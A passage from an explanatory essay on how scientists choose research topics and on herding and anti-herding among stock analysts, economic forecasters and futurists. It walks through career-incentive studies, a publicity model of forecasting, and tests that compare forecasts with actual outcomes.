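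Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to "Far away from the lamppost"*, welcomed the programme but doubted it was enough. The programme's first call for small projects offered up to seven grants of at most $100,000 each, for no more than a year. A scientist starting on an obscure gene might have to spend that year making the basic tools. The programme and the list of 500 also left out about 18,000 genes.

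NIH repeated the call every year until 2022. Sharma reports that it made 98 of these small awards, which covered more than 120 neglected proteins and had led to more than 60 papers by January 2024. Twenty-nine new or early-career scientists received funding. One group found that the protein RIOK3 plays a part in inflammation and in the body's defence against viruses. The group is now working with a company on a treatment for a form of lupus that affects the skin. Other scientists later won larger grants, including one for research on a protein involved in thinking and vocal communication.

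Sixty papers from 98 awards is a modest output so far, though some projects were recent and many biological studies take years to publish. The programme's budget also paid for tools that other scientists can use. But Sharma does not compare the funded proteins with similar unfunded ones, so it isn't clear how many of these papers would have appeared anyway. Attention to new genes was already changing for other reasons. By 2018, scientists had named 86 per cent of human genes in at least one title or abstract, according to Stoeger and Amaral, although new and recently studied genes still made up only a small share of the literature.

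Richardson and colleagues tried a much cheaper remedy, aimed at the stage where they had found that genes drop out. Their free app lets a scientist filter the list of genes from an experiment by how much has been published on each one and which methods could work on it. With an early version, they picked out *Sfpq*, a gene nobody had studied in connection with ageing. It led them to discover that long genes become less active as animals age. Two other groups published the same finding within three months, so they had competitors even though they had started from a neglected gene. No one has yet tested whether scientists who use the app choose different genes from those who don't. Funders could find out by giving it to a random half of their grant holders. They could also test grants for neglected genes by choosing at random which eligible genes receive them.

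## Economic forecasters and stock analysts

Economic forecasters and stock analysts mostly answer the same questions as their rivals, whereas biologists can pick a gene that nobody else studies. Economists forecast next year's growth or inflation, and stock analysts forecast companies' profits. Researchers can therefore use these forecasts to study opinion herding, in which people copy answers, but can learn little from them about how people choose topics.

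Economic forecasters and stock analysts are good subjects for testing herding because each forecast is a number with a date, which researchers can later compare with an official figure. Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI that way. Researchers can also follow the forecasters' careers to see whether employers punish or reward boldness. The same motives probably exist in other fields, since many professions have juniors who fear being wrong alone and independent experts who need attention. The effects may differ in size, however, because few other experts find out so soon whether they were right.

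### Careers and boldness

In both professions, the "consensus" is the average of the published forecasts. Scharfstein and Stein's theory of reputational herding suggests that people still building a reputation should stay close to it. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, tested this on brokerage analysts. They ranked each analyst against everyone else covering the same company on accuracy and on boldness, meaning distance from the consensus. They treated analysts who had disappeared from a large database of forecasts a year later as having lost their jobs.

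Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to stop forecasting after making inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to stop after making bold forecasts, even when their accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early and revised their forecasts more often.

The penalty for inaccuracy was modest. *Navigating Wall Street* (Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller, 2017) repeated part of the study with data from 2007 to 2013. The least accurate 5 per cent of analysts were 3.6 percentage points more likely than the others to disappear within a year, compared with 3.8 points in the original study. About 18 per cent of all analysts disappeared in a typical year.

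Some analysts who disappear, however, may have left for better jobs. Cen and colleagues used LinkedIn and similar sites to trace 1,825 analysts who had left, and found that 32 per cent had gone straight to hedge funds, mutual funds and other investors. Many analysts want such jobs, and bolder analysts were more likely than cautious ones to move to them, so some of the apparent penalty for boldness may reflect bold analysts finding better work. Hong and colleagues had thought such moves were rare, which may have been true of the years they studied. When Cen and colleagues excluded the analysts who made these moves, the link between inaccuracy and leaving became clearer, so the penalty for inaccuracy is better established than the penalty for boldness.

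Boldness also seems to matter less than it did. In *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, a master's dissertation covering 1983 to 2013, Marcelino (2015) found that bold analysts were more likely to leave, but that the effect weakened after 2003, when new conflict-of-interest rules took effect on Wall Street.

Employers treat some departures from the consensus better than others. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts from 1983 to 2000 as they moved between brokerages. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52 per cent more likely than others to move up to a prestigious firm. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were usually more optimistic than the consensus were 90 per cent more likely to move up. Optimism helps a brokerage sell shares, so an analyst could do well by departing from the consensus in the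 direction that suited the employer.

If young analysts do stay closer to the consensus, they may have a good reason. Someone with little information of their own should give more weight to other people's, as Ben did with Ana's forecast of AGI. Young analysts are herding only if they stay closer to the consensus than their lack of information justifies, and measuring their distance from the consensus can't show whether they do.

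Analysts who change jobs offer a slightly better comparison, because they are less secure in their position but are not novices. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after moving to a new employer, possibly because the workplace is unfamiliar, and that this has no significant effect on their overall accuracy. But they may also have to cover new companies, which would again leave them with less private knowledge to rely on.

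### Forecasting for publicity

Economists who forecast for the public seem to grow bolder with age. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont studied the forecasts from 118 economists and 15 computer models that Business Week printed at the end of each year from 1971 to 1992. Economists' forecasts of growth moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus for every ten years of experience, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), a noticeable difference when growth is often 2 or 3 per cent. The bolder forecasts were also less accurate.

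Most of the increase in radical forecasts with age came from 11 people who founded consulting firms bearing their own names. Forecasters who stayed with one employer hardly changed as they aged, so this may not be the same pattern as among stock analysts, where established people take risks that beginners can't. Lamont's explanation was that firm owners want publicity more, and that radical forecasts attract it. But eleven people are a small group, and some may have set up on their own because they already disagreed with their colleagues.

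*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) looked for the same pattern in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey and got results that contradict Lamont's. It suggests that a difference in how the two surveys work could explain both results. One obvious difference is that Business Week printed the forecasters' names beside their numbers, while the Philadelphia survey keeps individual answers anonymous. If this difference is the explanation, forecasters made bold predictions only when they could gain public recognition for them.

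Publicity would also explain why many economists regularly publish forecasts far from the consensus, even though the consensus is easy to look up and more accurate than almost every individual forecaster. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argue that a forecaster's job is to advertise the firm as well as to be accurate, and the press celebrates winners. In the 1990s *Business Week* ran a profile and photograph of the economist whose forecast had been closest the year before, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* honoured its winner at an annual dinner. Reporters have little reason to name the worst forecaster, so a bold forecast helps a forecaster much more if it is right than it hurts if it is wrong.

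In their model, all forecasters have the same information and know what the others are predicting. The forecasters who get the figure exactly right share the publicity equally. The expected pay for a forecast of *x* is

*w* − *s*(μ − *x*)² + *bP f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*)

Here *w* is the basic wage and μ is the best estimate, so the second term is the penalty for straying from μ. In the last term, *P* is the value of the publicity, *f*(*x*) is the probability that *x* is right, and *n*(*x*) is the number of people predicting it. The weights *s* and *b* measure how much the employer cares about accuracy and publicity.

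Suppose growth will be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 per cent, with probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, and the forecasters who are right share publicity worth 1. If ten forecasters all predict 3, each can expect 0.4/10 = 0.04. One who switches to 2 is half as likely to be right but would have the publicity to herself, so she can expect 0.2. Even with a penalty of 0.03 for straying by one point, she can expect 0.17. Others then switch until nobody gains by moving.

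| What the employer pays for | Predict 1% | Predict 2% | Predict 3% | Predict 4% | Predict 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Publicity only | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

All ten forecasters hold the same beliefs in every row. When only publicity counts, their predictions match the probabilities exactly, so an outsider would wrongly think they disagree. The average prediction is 3 per cent in every row, so a reader who uses the consensus is not misled. But a client who relies on an outlying forecaster may borrow too much or hire too many people.

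Laster and colleagues checked the model against twenty years of Blue Chip growth forecasts, sorting the forecasters by type of employer. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus. Those at banks and industrial companies, whose employers use the forecasts for their own decisions, stayed closest. Mitchell and Pearce found results consistent with this in a Wall Street Journal panel that forecast interest rates and exchange rates. Independent forecasters may also stray because they use unusual methods, or because people with unusual views prefer to work for themselves. More than one of these explanations may be true, and comparing employers can't distinguish between them.

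### Why closeness and convergence prove little

Forecasters who agree can publish very different numbers, so a wide range of forecasts doesn't prove that they think independently. Economists who read the same reports and use similar models will reach similar numbers on their own, so a narrow range or a strong correlation between forecasts doesn't prove copying either.

A forecaster who starts below the consensus and then revises upward may be reacting to the same news as everyone else rather than following them. Suppose that in May an analyst and all her rivals expect a euro to cost $1.10 in a year's time. A central bank then raises interest rates unexpectedly, and in June each of them separately changes the forecast to $1.14. Her old forecast was 4 cents below the June consensus, and she closed the whole gap, which looks like perfect herding. But when she revised, she could have seen only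 the May consensus, which her old forecast already matched.

Evidence of herding can depend heavily on which consensus researchers use. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, using data up to December 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasts for most currencies. When they compared revisions with the current consensus, 86 per cent of cases suggested herding. When they used the previous consensus instead, only 44 per cent gave a significant result.

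Even the 44 per cent needn't be herding, because a forecaster who publishes too high a number by mistake and corrects it the next month will usually move towards the consensus.

### Comparing forecasts with the outcome

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that avoids much of this trouble by comparing forecasts with actual outcomes. It starts from the idea that an honest forecast should take into account everything the analyst knows, including earlier forecasts. The outcome should then be as likely to exceed the forecast as to fall short of it, whether the forecast is above or below the consensus.

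Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $2.00 a share, but an analyst with favourable private information expects $2.20. Actual earnings are normally distributed around the analyst's estimate, with a standard deviation of 20 cents. An analyst who herds might publish $2.10, which actual earnings will exceed 69 per cent of the time. An analyst who anti-herds might publish $2.30, which they will exceed only 31 per cent of the time. If the private information is unfavourable and the analyst expects $1.80, the same 10-cent shifts towards or away from the consensus reverse these percentages.

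| | Forecast after good news | Chance the outcome is higher | Forecast after bad news | Chance the outcome is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $2.20 | 50% | $1.80 | 50% |
| Herding | $2.10 | 69% | $1.90 | 31% |
| Anti-herding | $2.30 | 31% | $1.70 | 69% |

The test then measures how often forecasts overshoot. A forecast above the consensus overshoots when the outcome is lower than the forecast, and one below the consensus overshoots when the outcome is higher. The average of the two rates is 50 per cent for honest analysts, 31 per cent for those who herd and 69 per cent for those who anti-herd.

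Taking the average protects the test from surprises that affect everyone. If an unexpected boom adds 10 cents to every company's earnings, honest forecasts above the consensus overshoot only 31 per cent of the time, which on its own would look like herding. But honest forecasts below the consensus then overshoot 69 per cent of the time, so the average is still 50 per cent. General optimism cancels out in the same way. Shared information doesn't distort the result either, because the test doesn't measure whether analysts resemble each other.

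Using this test, Bernhardt and colleagues found that stock analysts anti-herded, moving further from the consensus than their information justified. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2009) applied the method to German analysts in *Do German security analysts herd?* and also found anti-herding.

Analysts can exaggerate their differences from the consensus even if Hong and colleagues are right that young analysts are more cautious. Suppose a junior and a senior analyst both expect $2.20 when the consensus is $2.00. If the junior publishes $2.22 and the senior $2.30, the junior is more cautious, but both have overstated how far they are from the consensus. Hong and colleagues compared analysts with each other, while Bernhardt and colleagues compared forecasts with the outcome.

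Analysts can overshoot without wanting attention, though. Overconfident analysts do so sincerely because they trust their own information too much, and careless ones do so by mistake. If the honest estimate is the consensus of $2.00 and an analyst mistakenly publishes $2.10, the outcome will fall short of that forecast 69 per cent of the time, just as it would for a deliberate anti-herder. The test also describes a whole group, so a mixture of herders and anti-herders could score 50 per cent and appear honest.

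Allayioti and Garratt applied this test along with several others, and lean towards the explanation that the forecasts differ mainly because of forecasters' different views, noise and individual error. In a related test using forecast errors, 51 per cent of cases showed neither herding nor anti-herding, and most of the rest pointed to anti-herding. Forecasters also tended to revise their numbers too far. This pattern was statistically significant for only one of the nine currencies in forecasts one month ahead, but for all nine at six months. Allayioti and Garratt also tested a wide range of measures of uncertainty, including market volatility and geopolitical risk, and found little support for the common assumption that uncertain times drive forecasters together.

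### Evidence that still points to herding

Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, looked for herding in analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares instead of in their profit forecasts. Share prices moved more when a new recommendation was further from the consensus, and they took this as support for herding. Investors may discount recommendations that look copied, but a recommendation that agrees with the consensus also tends to repeat what the price already reflects, so it would move the price less even if the analyst had worked alone.

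*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for herding using mergers between brokerage houses, which change the number of analysts covering a company for reasons that have little to do with the company. In the paper's model, having more forecasters brings forecasts closer together if each forecaster wants to be near the others, and spreads them out if each wants to be different. The results strongly supported an incentive to herd.

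How much weight this deserves depends on whether the model fits. In the publicity example, increasing the number of forecasters from ten to forty also brings the forecasts closer together, even though each forecaster would prefer to stand alone. The publicity is still worth 1 in total, which is too little to compensate many of the forty for the loss of accuracy. Eight of the forty predict something other than 3 per cent, compared with four of the ten. The mergers are a good natural experiment, but the narrowing they reveal could have more than one cause.

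### What decides the direction

Most of the career evidence fits the idea that people herd when being wrong alone hurts them more than being right alone helps them, and anti-herd when the reverse is true. A junior analyst can lose a job over a bad year and gains little from a famous success. The founder of a consulting firm can turn one success into new clients, and few people will remember the misses. Banks that use forecasts for their own planning have no reason to pay for a striking one.

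Stock analysts as a group fit this pattern less well, because they overshoot even though they could lose their jobs. Perhaps the risk of dismissal is too small to restrain them, or perhaps they are overconfident and aren't responding to incentives at all.

The number of rivals also affects boldness, though more rivals don't always mean more of it. In the publicity example, two forecasters would both predict 3 per cent, because half the publicity for the most likely outcome is worth more than all the publicity for a less likely one, after accounting for the lost accuracy. With three forecasters, one would predict something else, and with ten, four would. Beyond that, the share who stand apart falls unless the audience grows along with the competition.

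If this is right, the easiest remedy is to change who gets attention. Newspapers could rank forecasters on ten years of results and publish the worst performers as well as the best, so that a bold forecast that failed would hurt the forecaster's reputation. Anonymous surveys go further by removing both the fear of embarrassment and the hope of fame, but they also remove a reason to be careful. Readers who only want a good forecast can use the consensus, as long as the forecasters haven't been copying each other.

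### Public thinkers and unusual scenarios

Writers and speakers who discuss the distant future resemble the founders of those consulting firms because they too sell their own names. The publicity model suggests that some of them would look for unusual scenarios, which could be useful. In that model, forecasters who care only about publicity spread themselves across scenarios in proportion to probability. In 2019, Hanson wanted futurists to divide their attention in roughly this way. The desire for publicity could therefore lead some people to study scenarios that a more modest profession would neglect.

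But in the model, only correct forecasters get publicity, which keeps them from straying too far from what is likely. Nobody will know for decades who was right about brain emulation or a volcanic winter, so until then an audience has to reward something else, probably a vivid story. Thinkers who want attention might then crowd onto the same few exciting scenarios and neglect dull ones, however likely. This is an inference from economists whose forecasts come due within a year, and the closest to direct evidence for it is Lamont's finding on 11 founders.

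People who study an unusual scenario are anti-herding if they publicly give it better odds than they believe it has, but not if they admit that it is unlikely. One sign of anti-herding would be refusing to bet at the odds they stated.
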